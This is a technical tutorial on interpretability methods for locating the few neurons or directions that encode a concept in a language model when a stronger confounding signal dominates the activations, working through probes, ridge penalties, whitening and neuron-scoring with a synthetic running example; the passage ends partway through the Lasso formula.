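# Finding the few neurons or directions that encode a concept when a stronger signal dominates a model's activations

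## The problem: few samples, many dimensions and a stronger unrelated signal

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a trained neural network by examining its *activations*, the vectors of numbers that each layer computes for a given input. A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and each layer computes a vector for every token, usually with a few thousand entries. Researchers record these vectors while the model reads a set of texts, then search them for signs of a *concept*, a property such as a noun being plural, a statement being false or a passage being Python code.

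The trace may sit in a single number or spread across many. A *neuron* is one coordinate of the activation vector inside a feed-forward layer, the part of the network that applies the same simple nonlinear function to each coordinate separately. A *direction* is a unit vector in activation space, and reading it means taking a weighted sum of all the coordinates. A neuron is a direction that points along one axis. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) give a reason to look at neurons in particular. They argue that a single neuron is more likely to mean something on its own than a single coordinate of the residual stream, because the nonlinear function acts on one neuron at a time. The residual stream is the running sum of layer outputs that the network passes from layer to layer.

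Researchers usually search with a *probe*, a simple classifier, most often linear, trained on activations to predict the concept. A linear probe multiplies each coordinate by a weight, sums the results and predicts the concept when the sum passes a threshold. Gurnee and colleagues trained *k-sparse probes*, which use at most *k* neurons, for more than 100 properties in seven models. With *k* = 1, training amounts to finding the single most informative neuron.

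A probe's results depend on its examples. Gurnee and colleagues describe a search for neurons that respond to politicians. If the examples are politicians' names and other people's names, a neuron for political content in general will separate them just as well. If the examples are politicians' names and random words, a neuron for people will also separate them. Political content and personhood are *confounds* here, meaning other properties that affect the activations and may correlate with the concept label in the sample.

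### A grammatical property in a multilingual model

In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) looked for where two multilingual models, Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B, encode number (singular or plural), gender, tense and other grammatical categories. They took grammatically annotated sentences in 23 languages, summed each sentence's activations at the middle layer, and trained a separate probe for every pair of concept and language. They then decomposed the activations with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary, and picked the 32 features that most influenced each probe. Up to half of these features recurred from one language to another. One of them ranked among the most influential in all 15 languages that inflect for gender.

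Training one probe per language holds the language constant, so the probe cannot use it as a cue. If a researcher pools the languages, the probe can, and the language signal is strong. In *Language steering in latent space to mitigate unintended code-switching*, Goncharov, Kondusov and Zaytsev (2025) fed translations of the same 50 sentences in five languages to two small models. They then computed the principal components of the activations, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. At the final layer, a classifier using only the first component could tell two languages apart with 96 to 100% accuracy. They argue that language becomes the dominant source of variance when the meaning stays constant across sentences. *How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs* (2025) reports that linear probes in six models identified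 the language with over 90% accuracy at every layer after the initial embedding.

Grammar and language can nonetheless occupy different directions. In *The Geometry of Multilingual Language Model Representations*, Chang, Tu and Bergen (2022) found that XLM-R, an older multilingual model, has axes that separate languages and perpendicular axes that encode part of speech and word position regardless of language. This gives some hope that number and tense also have their own directions, even when a stronger signal dominates.

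The stronger signal is not always language. For the English–Hindi pair in one of their models, Goncharov and colleagues concluded that the largest variance came from some other component they had not explored. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) reports that two components hold 98% of the variance at many layers of BLOOM, Qwen3 and SmolLM3 models. (*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) traces a similar dominance, by a single component, to a few extreme activations.) A probe restricted to those two components identified the language no better than chance, while a probe on everything else reached 96 to 99%. Deleting the top component of such a model would therefore remove something else and leave language in place.

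Labelled examples are scarce, while activation vectors have thousands of coordinates. *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025), which searches for tense and aspect, uses 281 sentences for evaluation, and some of its grammatical classes have fewer than ten examples.

### The running example

A small synthetic dataset lets us measure these effects because we know the true answer in advance. Its activation matrix *X* has *n* = 200 rows, one per example, and *d* = 4,000 columns, one per neuron. Each example *i* has a concept label *y* and a confound value *c*, both equal to +1 or −1, and each concept class has 100 examples. We build the dataset as follows.

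- Every neuron carries independent random noise with variance 1.
- In 5 *concept neurons*, the averages of the two classes differ by 1. Each of these neurons adds *y*/2 to its noise.
- In 400 other neurons, the *confound neurons*, the activation includes 5*c*.
- The remaining 3,595 neurons hold noise alone.

| Source | Neurons | Variance per neuron | Total variance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
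| Confound | 400 | 25 | 10,000 | 71.4% |
| Noise | 4,000 | 1 | 4,000 | 28.6% |
| Concept | 5 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.009% |

The confound thus accounts for about 71% of the variance and the concept for about 0.01%. All of the confound's variance lies along one direction, which weights the 400 confound neurons equally, so principal component analysis puts that direction first. There is some evidence that real models also spread signals over many neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports that a language model has many language-specific neurons distributed through the network, and that none of them controls the output language by itself.

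The concept's signal is weak but usable. A classifier that averages the five concept neurons and ignores the rest labels about 87% of new examples correctly, and no classifier can do better from the concept neurons alone. A classifier that uses only one of the five labels about 69% correctly.

### What chance alone produces

A linear probe can fit any labeling of 200 points in 4,000 dimensions if the points are in general position (no three on a line, no four in a plane, and so on). Thomas Cover's 1965 work on linear separation contains the general result: if *n* points in *d* dimensions are in general position and *n* is at most *d* + 1, then for every possible assignment of labels some hyperplane separates the positives from the negatives. A linear probe has *d* weights and one offset, so it has *d* + 1 unknowns, and requiring it to output the right label on each example gives *n* equations.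 In general position those equations are independent, so they have a solution whenever *n* does not exceed *d* + 1.

In the running example, a researcher could shuffle the 200 labels at random and still train a probe to 100% accuracy on them. The same would be true with up to 4,001 examples, and by Cover's count a probe could still perfectly fit half of all possible labellings of 8,002 examples. Perfect training accuracy therefore gives no information about the concept, but accuracy on held-out examples does, because a probe trained on shuffled labels scores only about 50% on them.

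Limiting the probe to a few neurons removes most of this freedom and brings in a different problem, because someone has to choose the neurons. The correlation between a pure noise neuron and the label is never exactly zero in a finite sample. It varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√*n*. The largest of *d* such values, in units of that standard deviation, grows like √(2 ln *d*), so the largest chance correlation among *d* noise neurons is roughly

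√(2 ln *d* / *n*).

For 4,000 neurons and 200 examples, the approximation gives a maximum chance correlation of 0.29, slightly above the typical value of about 0.27. It depends on the number of neurons only through the logarithm, so searching 100 layers of 4,000 neurons raises it to only 0.36. The number of examples matters much more, and quadrupling it halves the chance correlation. *Challenges of Big Data Analysis* (2013) shows in simulations that the maximum grows with dimension, and *Are Discoveries Spurious?* (2015) approximates the distribution of the maximum by that of the largest coordinate of a random Gaussian vector.

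A concept neuron's true correlation with the label is 0.45, which is clearly above the noise at 200 examples. At about 83 examples, the formula also gives 0.45 for the best noise neuron, so a ranking by correlation would start to mix the two. Noise is a bigger problem when searching for combinations of neurons, because there are about 8.5 × 10¹⁵ ways to choose five neurons out of 4,000. Taking just the five noise neurons with the highest individual correlations gives a combined correlation with the label of about 0.5, compared with 0.75 for the five concept neurons.

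### A confound that is merely large, and one that goes along with the label

More examples cure chance. Whether they also cure the confound depends on how it relates to the label.

In case A the confound is independent of the label, since a fair coin toss decides each example's value of *c*. But the two classes rarely get the same number of examples with *c* = +1, so their averages on the confound neurons differ by chance. This gap has a standard deviation of 0.7, and in about one dataset in seven it exceeds 1, the real gap on the concept neurons. All 400 confound neurons shift together because they share the same coin tosses, so a researcher who ranks neurons by the raw difference in means would then put all 400 above the five concept neurons. Dividing each neuron's activations by their spread shrinks the gap on the confound neurons about fivefold. Collecting ten times as many examples reduces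 the standard deviation of the original gap to 0.22, and picking examples so that each class has 50 with *c* = +1 removes the imbalance.

In case B the confound is correlated with the label. Of the 100 positives, 80 have *c* = +1, compared with only 20 of the 100 negatives. In the multilingual search, this would happen if most of the plural sentences were French and most of the singular ones German. The class averages now differ by 6 on every confound neuron and by 1 on a concept neuron. Rescaling no longer solves the problem, because the confound neurons still correlate more strongly with the label (0.59) than the concept neurons do (0.45). Collecting more examples in the same way doesn't help either, because they would have the same imbalance.

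Held-out accuracy doesn't reveal that a probe relies on the confound in case B either, if the held-out examples have the same imbalance. Guessing the label from the confound alone is right 80% of the time. The best possible use of the concept neurons is right 87% of the time, and the best use of both about 90%, so training a probe for accuracy favors including the confound. Breaking the link between the concept and the confound requires balanced examples, a label for the confound so that it can be removed, or an assumption about where it lies. *Probing the Probes* (2025) adds that a researcher who trains a probe for a concept and gets good accuracy is prone to confirmation bias and may trust too readily that the probe captures the concept.

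### Why anyone wants a few neurons, and what they may claim about them

A probe on all 4,000 neurons would often be accurate enough, but researchers prefer a short list, partly because a person can examine a handful of neurons one by one by looking at the texts that activate them. A short list also takes less computation to monitor. *NeuroActiSep* (2026) detects factual errors in language models' answers from sets of between 4 and 256 feed-forward neurons, in a single pass through the model, which suits a monitor that has to run all the time. A short list may also allow targeted edits. Brinkmann and colleagues changed the number, gender or tense of a model's translations by setting a few autoencoder features to artificial values. They chose features over neurons because changing a neuron often disturbs unrelated concepts too.

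These purposes depend on different claims. The weakest is that a probe can decode the concept from the activations. Held-out accuracy above a sensible baseline supports this claim but provides little evidence about how the network itself works. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) demonstrates this with BERT, an early language model, after replacing its weights with random numbers. On 300 film-review sentences, a simple probe still predicted positive or negative sentiment with better than trivial accuracy, although the random network had learned nothing about sentiment. Presumably the network's activations preserve enough information about which words occur in a sentence for the probe to predict its sentiment.

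A stronger claim is that the concept is located in the chosen units. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) requires such a set to be unique (no other set does equally well), stable (a repeated search returns the same set) and causally privileged (intervening on it has effects that intervening on comparable neurons lacks). A set can detect the concept well without meeting these conditions. In the *NeuroActiSep* experiments, random sets from the same layers performed competitively with the selected neurons. Selection helped most when very few neurons were allowed, while a few hundred random neurons recovered much of the signal. This hardly matters for a low-compute monitor, but it seriously undermines a claim about where the model stores its knowledge of its own errors.

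Only an intervention can test the third claim, that the model uses these units downstream, and what the intervention shows depends on what the researcher measures. When Brinkmann and colleagues deleted the most widely shared quarter of the multilingual features in Llama-3, the probes' average accuracy fell to 64%, almost as low as the 61% after they deleted all of them. This shows that the probes relied on those features. The evidence that the model uses them comes from the translation experiment, in which the model's own output changed.

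In the running example, the five concept neurons support the first claim, and they support the second by construction. The third can't be tested in this example because no later computation uses the matrix.

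## How linear probes weigh high-variance and low-variance directions

A probe trained on all 4,000 neurons of the running example divides its weight among the concept neurons, the confound neurons and the neurons that hold only noise. The division depends heavily on the size of the penalty on the probe's weights. If the penalty is too small, much of the weight goes to noise, and if it is too large, the weight goes to whatever varies most, which here is the confound.

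### The weight on each principal component

The calculation is simplest for a *ridge probe*, a linear regression with a ridge penalty, which is proportional to the sum of squared weights. If we subtract the average from each neuron's activations and from the labels, the probe needs no offset. We can then describe each activation vector by its coordinates along the principal components instead of the neurons. This loses no information and leaves the penalty unchanged, because the sum of squared weights is the same for any set of perpendicular axes.

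Write *z_ik* for the coordinate of example *i* along component *k*, and *y_i* for its label. The probe picks the weights *w_k* that minimise

Σ_i (Σ_k *w_k* *z_ik* − *y_i*)² + λ Σ_k *w_k*²,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Principal components are uncorrelated in the sample, so for any two different components the products of their coordinates sum to zero over the examples. The cross terms in the square therefore vanish, and the problem splits into a separate one for each component: minimise Σ_i (*w* *z_i* − *y_i*)² + λ*w*². Setting the derivative with respect to *w* to zero gives

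*w* = Σ_i *z_i* *y_i* / (Σ_i *z_i*² + λ) = cov(*z*, *y*) / (var(*z*) + λ/*n*).

*Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) derives this formula to explain why some probes find directions that a network doesn't use. λ/*n* acts as a floor under the variance. A component whose variance is far above the floor gets nearly the same weight as it would without a penalty, and a component whose variance is far below it gets a weight roughly proportional to its covariance alone.

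At λ = 0 the probe is ordinary least squares, and each weight is the covariance divided by the variance. As λ grows very large, the variance stops mattering and the weights become proportional to the covariances. For two balanced classes labelled +1 and −1, the covariance of a coordinate with the label is half the gap between the two class averages, so a very strong ridge penalty turns the probe towards the difference in means. (Unequal classes change the factor of one half but not the direction.)

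### Two opposite failures

Suppose a component has no real relation to the label. Its chance correlation with the label is still about 1/√*n*, so its covariance is typically about σ_v σ_y/√*n*, where σ_v and σ_y are the standard deviations of the component and the label. Least squares divides this by σ_v², so the weight on pure noise is of order

σ_y / (σ_v √*n*),

which grows without limit as the component's variance shrinks. With 8,000 examples and a label of variance 1, a noise component of variance 1 gets a weight of about 0.01, and one of variance 0.0001 gets about 1.1. A ridge penalty with λ/*n* = 1 cuts the second weight to about 0.0001. Statisticians have known about this instability at least since Arthur Hoerl and Robert Kennard's 1970 work on ridge regression, but their concern was bad predictions on new data.

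The inflation is worst when the number of examples is close to the number of dimensions. The running example has far fewer examples than neurons, so only 199 components have any variance in the sample, and they contain the noise from all 4,000 neurons. Each noise component then has a sample variance of roughly 12 to 30, so none is close to zero. Least squares is still unreliable here because it can fit any labels exactly.

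A strong penalty has the opposite problem. In case A, the confound correlates with the label only by chance, typically by about 0.07. The five concept neurons combine into one direction, with variance 2.25 and a covariance with the label of about 1.1. The 400 confound neurons combine into another, with variance 10,001 and a covariance with the label of 0.07 × 100, or about 7.1. The table is calculated from the formula, and its last two columns are each weight multiplied by how far its coordinate moves with *y* or *c*.

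| λ/*n* | Concept weight | Confound weight | Ratio of weights | Ratio of effects on the output | Accuracy on new examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.0007 | 700 | 7.9 | 87% |
| 15 | 0.065 | 0.0007 | 92 | 1.0 | 75% |
| 100 | 0.011 | 0.0007 | 16 | 0.17 | 50% |
| Very large | proportional to 1.1 | proportional to 7.1 | 0.16 | 0.002 | 50% |

At λ/*n* = 100, the concept still has 16 times the weight of the confound, but accuracy falls to chance. The confound's coordinate is about +100 or −100 on every example, while the concept shifts its own coordinate by only 1.1 either way, so the confound determines nearly every prediction. Inspecting weights without the scale of the activations they multiply is therefore misleading, and here it would suggest that the probe had found the concept.

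The table makes least squares look better than it would be in practice, because it leaves out the noise and assumes that the concept has a component to itself. Random matrix theory implies that principal component analysis of 4,000 neurons needs more than roughly 2,600 examples to begin to pick out a direction with so little extra variance. With 200 examples, the concept's signal is spread over many components that consist mostly of noise.

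### Max-margin classifiers and whitening

Most researchers train probes with logistic regression instead of squared error, so the ridge formula doesn't apply exactly. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) shows that logistic regression has a similar preference for high-variance directions. The paper starts from the *max-margin classifier*, which has the smallest sum of squared weights that keeps every example at least a fixed distance on the right side of the boundary. When the data are perfectly separable, logistic regression approaches this classifier as its ridge penalty goes to zero, or when gradient descent trains it without a penalty. By Cover's result, the 200 points of the running example are always separable.

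To see the preference, rescale each component to variance 1 and write *v_k* for the weight on the rescaled coordinate. The original weight is *v_k* divided by the component's standard deviation, so the sum of squared weights becomes

Σ_k *v_k*² / var(*z_k*).

A classifier that uses a high-variance component thus incurs a smaller penalty for the same effect on its output. In the running example, the penalty for using the confound is about 4,400 times smaller than for using the concept. Dividing each neuron's activation by its standard deviation reduces this ratio only to about 210, because the 400 confound neurons still vary together.

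In case B, the confound agrees with the label on 160 of the 200 examples, so a max-margin classifier can use the confound for those 160 and fit the remaining 40 with noise neurons. Holstege and colleagues describe this pattern in a similar synthetic dataset.

*Whitening* rescales the activations so that every direction has equal variance and no two are correlated. Each *v_k* then costs the same, and the discount for high-variance directions disappears. Holstege and colleagues also report gains on standard benchmarks. But with the ordinary sample covariance, whitening also removes the protection that the ridge penalty gave against noise. Every component now has variance 1, so ridge regression on the whitened data gives each whitened coordinate the weight cov(*z*, *y*) / (σ_v (1 + λ/*n*)). Translated back to the original coordinate, this is

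*w* = cov(*z*, *y*) / (σ_v² (1 + λ/*n*)),

which is the least-squares weight divided by a constant that is the same for every component. Changing λ shrinks the whole probe and never turns it, so no amount of ridge penalty will suppress a noisy low-variance direction after whitening of this kind.

Holstege and colleagues note that when there are many features relative to the number of examples, the sample covariance can be nearly singular, and whitening then greatly inflates coordinates that carry little information. They use a shrinkage estimator that adjusts each sample variance before whitening. A simpler version adds a constant δ to every variance. Ridge regression on the whitened activations is then equivalent to ridge regression on the original activations with a floor that is always below δ. Shrinkage therefore restores some of the protection against noise, but also some of the preference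 for high-variance directions.

### A test of which directions the model uses

The formula predicts which directions a probe will weigh heavily but not whether the model uses them. To test whether it does, Emneby and colleagues found directions for the same quantity with an ordinary least-squares probe, a ridge probe, and *Distributed Alignment Search* (DAS). DAS uses gradient descent to find a direction where intervening changes the model's output in the intended way. It doesn't optimise for decoding, so it provides a causal reference point for the probes.

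Emneby and colleagues' toy model is a four-layer transformer with activations of 64 numbers, trained to predict sequences from a hidden Markov model, a random process that moves between three hidden states and emits a token at each step. An optimal predictor must track the *belief*, which is the probability of each hidden state given the tokens so far. The correct belief can be computed exactly, as can the correct next-token distribution for any belief. They enumerated every sequence of one to eight tokens, fitted probes to the belief, and then shifted the activations so that the probe's output moved to a chosen target belief. The *intervention loss* is the mean squared difference between the model's output after the shift and the correct output for the target belief.

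They also probed Llama-2-7B for people's birth years, using 8,000 prompts of the form "{name} was born in 19" and the 4,096 activations of layer 8 at the last token of the name. To test a direction, they took two people, replaced the first person's coordinate along it with the second person's, and checked whether the model's predicted decade moved towards the second person's. The intervention loss is the mean squared error in decades, on a scale from 0 to 9.

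| Model | Direction | Probe loss | Intervention loss | Variance along the direction | Angle to the DAS direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy transformer | Least squares | 0.000095 | 0.214 | 0.00000001 | 89.8° |
| Toy transformer | Ridge | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.1 | 28.9° |
| Toy transformer | DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.7 | 0° |
| Llama-2-7B | Least squares | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
| Llama-2-7B | Ridge | 0.25 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 26.3° |
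| Llama-2-7B | DAS | 0.69 | 6.4 | 8.3 | 0° |

The least-squares probe decodes best in both models but is useless for intervention. In Llama-2, its intervention loss of 13.7 equals the loss with no intervention, and its direction is nearly perpendicular to the one DAS found. The ridge probe decodes worse, but its direction is within 30 degrees of the DAS direction, even though the probe was fitted only to decode. The square roots of the Llama-2 intervention losses give errors of about 3.7 decades for least squares, 2.7 for ridge and 2.5 for DAS, so even the best direction moves the model's answer only part of the way to the target.

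The variances fit the theory. The best ridge penalty for Llama-2 was λ = 10,000, which sets the floor λ/*n* at 1.25, far above the least-squares direction's variance of 0.021. Emneby and colleagues also measured how strongly each of the 4,096 components covaries with birth year. The covariance was more than three standard errors from zero for 120 components, compared with about 11 expected from noise alone. A small minority of components therefore seem to have a real relation to birth year, and least squares spreads its weight over the rest as well.

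Components that have no effect individually might still matter in combination. To check this, Emneby and colleagues used DAS to search within the 100 components that the least-squares probe weighted most, and found no direction that changed the model's output. The check is partial because those 100 components hold only about 35% of the probe's squared weight.

Ordinary validation would have rejected the least-squares probe in Llama-2 but not in the toy transformer. Emneby and colleagues fitted and scored the main probes on the same data, but they also report a test with 20% of the data held out. In Llama-2, the least-squares probe's loss rose from 0.05 on the training examples to 0.38 on the held-out ones, while the ridge probe's went from 0.27 to 0.28. In the toy transformer, the least-squares probe's held-out loss was still about a tenth of the ridge probe's, even though the least-squares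 probe had almost no effect on the output.

The toy result is harder to explain than the Llama-2 one because the toy dataset contains every possible sequence, so the sampling-noise argument doesn't apply. Emneby and colleagues leave open where the small covariances come from. About 92% of the least-squares probe's squared weight is on one direction with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸, which is so small that it may come from rounding error.

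There are other reasons for caution about ridge. Emneby and colleagues chose the penalty by its intervention loss, which requires an intervention with a known correct result, and most concepts don't have one. They tested one language model and one numerical property, and their theory covers regression on continuous targets. It proves that least squares is prone to a particular failure, but not that ridge finds the directions a network uses. The choice of penalty also matters a great deal, since intervention loss rose again in both models when they increased the penalty too far.

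### The best classifier and the concept's own direction

Even with unlimited data, the weights of the best classifier need not point along the concept. Suppose that, in the running example, one concept neuron, A, also receives the confound and holds *y*/2 + 5*c* plus noise, while a confound neuron, B, holds 5*c* plus noise. B contains no information about the concept. Yet the best linear classifier on the two neurons gives A a weight of 1 and B a weight of −0.96, because subtracting B cancels most of the confound in A. This raises accuracy from at most 60% with A alone to 64%. Someone who used the weights to locate the concept would wrongly conclude that both neurons encode it about equally.

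This problem came up in brain imaging before interpretability. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2014) distinguishes the *filter*, the weights that extract a signal from the data, from the *pattern*, the way the signal appears in the data. It also gives a method for converting a filter into a pattern. *Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes from minimally invasive recordings* uses this method to find which cortical areas contributed to a speech decoder, multiplying the decoder's weights by the covariance matrix of the data and then rescaling by the variance of the decoder's output.

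This conversion multiplies the probe's weight on each principal component by that component's variance. A least-squares weight is the component's covariance with the label divided by the same variance, so only the covariance remains. Converting a least-squares probe therefore gives the difference in class means, which a researcher can compute directly without training a probe. In the two-neuron example, the class means differ by 1 on A and, apart from sampling noise, by 0 on B.

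Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Neural Space*, tested both kinds of direction in image classifiers. They added timestamps to photographs of skin lesions, changed the brightness of hand X-rays and generated cartoon birds with interchangeable parts. They then compared activations for the same image with and without the concept to find the true concept direction. In all 13 convolutional layers of one network, VGG16, the pattern was closer to the true direction than the weights of a support vector machine (a max-margin classifier that tolerates some errors) were. The support vector machine was better at distinguishing images with the concept from images without it.

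Pahde and colleagues found that a more accurate direction helped when they retrained the networks to stop using the timestamp as a shortcut. They penalised each network for its sensitivity to the estimated direction, then tested it on images that all had a timestamp. VGG16 scored 28% before retraining, 36% after retraining with the support vector machine's direction and 69% after retraining with the pattern. A Vision Transformer scored 73% with the pattern and 72% with a logistic regression direction, so the benefit depends on the network. Pahde and colleagues recommend keeping the classifier's weights for detecting whether a concept is present.

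The pattern's own weakness is that it weighs each component by its covariance with the label and ignores how noisy the component is. As the last row of the table for case A shows, if the confound happens to have a correlation of 0.07 with the label, the pattern points more than six times as strongly along the confound as along the concept. In case B, the ratio is about 50 to one.

Noise in the class averages also blurs the pattern. In the running example with the confound perfectly balanced, the difference in means from 200 examples has a cosine similarity of only about 0.24 with the true concept direction (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). A typical chance imbalance in the confound lowers it to 0.13. Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) measured the same effect in language models in *From Stories to Features*. They had language models write pairs of stories that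 share a setup and differ in one of 1,036 concept contrasts, such as honesty and deception, and took the difference in mean activations.

With eight stories on each side, these vectors ranked unseen stories well. The median AUROC (the probability that a random story with the concept scores above a random story with its opposite) was 0.81 to 0.93, depending on the model. But two vectors from separate sets of eight stories had a cosine similarity of only 0.39 to 0.47. If their errors are independent, each has a cosine similarity of about 0.6 to 0.7 with the vector that unlimited stories would give. With 128 stories on each side, the similarity between two estimates rose to at least 0.91, and with 500 it was above 0.99. The vectors therefore classified well with far fewer stories than a stable direction required, even though Scherbakov and colleagues matched their stories to keep everything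 but the concept constant.

### Where concepts lie in the variance spectrum

Evidence conflicts on whether concepts occupy high-variance or low-variance directions, which makes it harder to choose a penalty. The experiment on Llama-2 might suggest high variance, since the directions that moved the output had several hundred times the variance of the least-squares direction, or nearly that. *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts* (Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal, 2026) reports that concept directions avoid high-variance directions in 17 language models.

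Researchers extracted 27 concepts, such as male and female or verb tenses, from pairs of words, then measured how each concept's direction is spread across directions sorted by variance. Starting from the highest-variance direction, they recorded the share of total variance covered by the time they had collected half of the concept vector's squared length. This share averaged 93% for concept vectors and 76% for random vectors. But there was essentially no gap in the two Llama 3.2 models, and in OLMoE, which routes each token to a few of its many sub-networks, concept vectors were closer to the high-variance end than random vectors.

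Subtracting the activations of paired words cancels whatever the two have in common, which could by itself remove the high-variance part. To check for this, Acharya and colleagues repeated the measurement with sparse autoencoder features in three models and with probes in two, and again found concentration at the low-variance end. They consider the probes a conservative test because a ridge penalty should favour high-variance directions.

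That argument is weaker than it looks because its spectrum describes the unembedding matrix rather than the activations. This matrix converts the final activations into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a high-variance direction in its spectrum is one along which the tokens' rows differ a lot. The ridge penalty favours directions along which the activations vary a lot, and these can be different. Acharya and colleagues acknowledge that a spectrum of activation covariances might look different.

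So the two results don't contradict each other. They concern different spectra, layers (the final layer and layer 8) and kinds of property, and Llama-2-7B isn't among the 17 models. Also, the ridge direction for birth year has high variance only compared with the least-squares direction. Its variance of 3.8 is about 6,700 times smaller than that of the largest component (25,570), which the ridge probe largely ignored.

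Other measurements on activations also show that useful directions can hold much less variance than the top ones. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) compares a probe direction for truth with the highest-variance direction perpendicular to it. On two of its tasks, the truth direction held 1.0% and 0.7% of the variance at layer 25, while the perpendicular direction held 33% and 36%. The truth direction's share varies a good deal between tasks. In a space with thousands of dimensions, an average direction holds a few hundredths of a percent of the variance, so a direction with 1% is far below the top component but still above almost all the others.

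How much the highest-variance directions affect the output depends on the model. *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (Quemy, 2026) nudged the final layer of GPT-2 by equal amounts along different directions and measured how far the next-token distribution moved, in nats, a unit of information. The average shift was 0.12 nats for the eight highest-variance directions, 0.56 for eight random directions, and 6.0 for the eight directions that theory predicted would matter most for the output. Two components hold 90% of the variance in that layer, and removing the variation along them has almost no effect. In the final layers of Pythia and Qwen2.5, however, ranking directions by variance gave roughly the same order as ranking them by effect on the output.

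Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, examined 18 models and found that the direction of the token the model is about to predict is nearly perpendicular to the main axes of variance. Yet disrupting the highest-variance directions that remained after removing that token's direction changed the output immediately. Disrupting the next group changed it several tokens later, and the low-variance remainder was also necessary for generation. Guda measured variance across sets of prompts, while Quemy measured it across positions in Wikipedia text, which may explain part of the difference.

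The common practice of keeping only the first few principal components before training a probe is therefore risky for a weak concept. In the running example, the first component is the confound, and with 200 examples the next ones are mostly noise, so the top ten would contain almost no information about the concept.

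## Algorithms that choose a few neurons

The problem is to choose the *k* of a layer's *d* neurons that let a linear probe predict the concept best. For *k* = 1, a computer can test every neuron. A layer of 4,000 neurons has about 8 million pairs, which is still manageable, but there are too many sets of five to test them all. The general problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the number of neurons. In practice, researchers either score neurons individually or train a probe so that only a few of its weights are nonzero.

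Earlier probing studies had used several of these algorithms. Gurnee and colleagues added two more and applied the methods to the Pythia suite, seven models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and 12,288 to 524,288 neurons. They probed for properties including the language of a parliamentary speech, the programming language of a source file, parts of speech, two-word compounds such as "social security", and the occupation of a named person. For each property and layer, they selected neurons with several algorithms, trained probes for a range of *k*, and scored them on held-out text.

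### Sparsity depends on the axes

A short list of neurons can work only if the concept lies along a few of the axes. In the running example, the difference between the class averages has length √5 ≈ 2.24 and lies entirely on five neurons. If we rotate the activations at random, it spreads over all 4,000 coordinates, with about 0.035 on each. The sampling error of a difference in means is at least 0.14 per coordinate, so no coordinate stands out. A ridge probe would be exactly as accurate after the rotation, because its penalty doesn't depend on the axes.

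The nonlinear function gives some reason to expect feed-forward neurons to be meaningful axes. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by multiplying the activations of early layers in a one-billion-parameter model by random matrices, then training single-coordinate probes to detect compound words. The 50 best real neurons predicted better than the 50 best coordinates in the random bases. Other concepts were not sparse. Sparse probes did poorly at detecting false statements, and accuracy kept rising until *k* reached about 1,024, where it was 90%. The researchers suspect that even this probe detected something like surprise at an unexpected completion.

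### Scoring neurons one at a time

The fastest method ranks neurons by the absolute difference in means,

*s_j* = (average of neuron *j* over positives) − (average of neuron *j* over negatives),

and keeps the top *k*. Under case A of the running example, where the confound is independent of the label, a concept neuron scores 1 on average with a sampling error of 0.14. A confound neuron typically scores 0.7 because of the chance imbalance in *c*. Each neuron's own noise then adds or subtracts a little, and the largest of the 400 reaches about 1.1. At this typical imbalance about seven confound neurons score above 1, so a top-five list would mix the two groups.

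The *t-score* divides the difference by its standard error:

*t_j* = *s_j* / (σ_j √(1/*n*₊ + 1/*n*₋)).

Here σ_j is the neuron's standard deviation within a class, and *n*₊ and *n*₋ are the numbers of positive and negative examples. With 100 of each, the square root is 0.14. A confound neuron in case A has σ_j of about 5.1, so its typical t-score is about 1. A concept neuron has σ_j = 1 and scores about 7. For two classes, ranking by t-score gives the same order as ranking by correlation with the label or by the F-statistic, which is the square of *t*.

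The t-score also fails in case B, where the confound agrees with the label on 80% of examples. A confound neuron has a difference of 6 and a σ_j of about 4.1, so its t-score is about 10.

| Score | Concept neuron | Best noise neuron | Confound neuron, case A | Best of 400 confound neurons, case A | Confound neuron, case B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 6 |
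| t-score | 7 | 4 | 1 | 1.5 | 10 |

*Mutual information* measures, in bits, how much a neuron's value reduces uncertainty about the label. It can detect neurons that a comparison of averages misses, such as one that takes extreme values in both directions for positive examples and stays near zero for negative ones, although a linear probe couldn't use such a neuron by itself. In the running example, mutual information leads to the same conclusion as the t-score. A concept neuron has 0.16 bits of information about the label. A confound neuron has none in case A but 0.28 bits in case B, because its value determines *c* almost perfectly.

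With all three scores, a neuron's score does not depend on the other neurons on the list. In case B, the first 400 neurons would therefore be near-copies of the same signal, and a probe on the top five would be right about 80% of the time, no better than a probe on the first one alone.

### Penalties that set weights to zero

*L1 logistic regression* trains a probe on all the neurons at once and adds a cost on the sum of absolute weights. The squared-error version, the Lasso, shows most simply how this selects neurons. With every neuron scaled to variance 1, it minimises

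½ · average of (*y_i* − Σ_j *w_j* *x_ij*)² + λ₁ Σ_j |*w_j*|,

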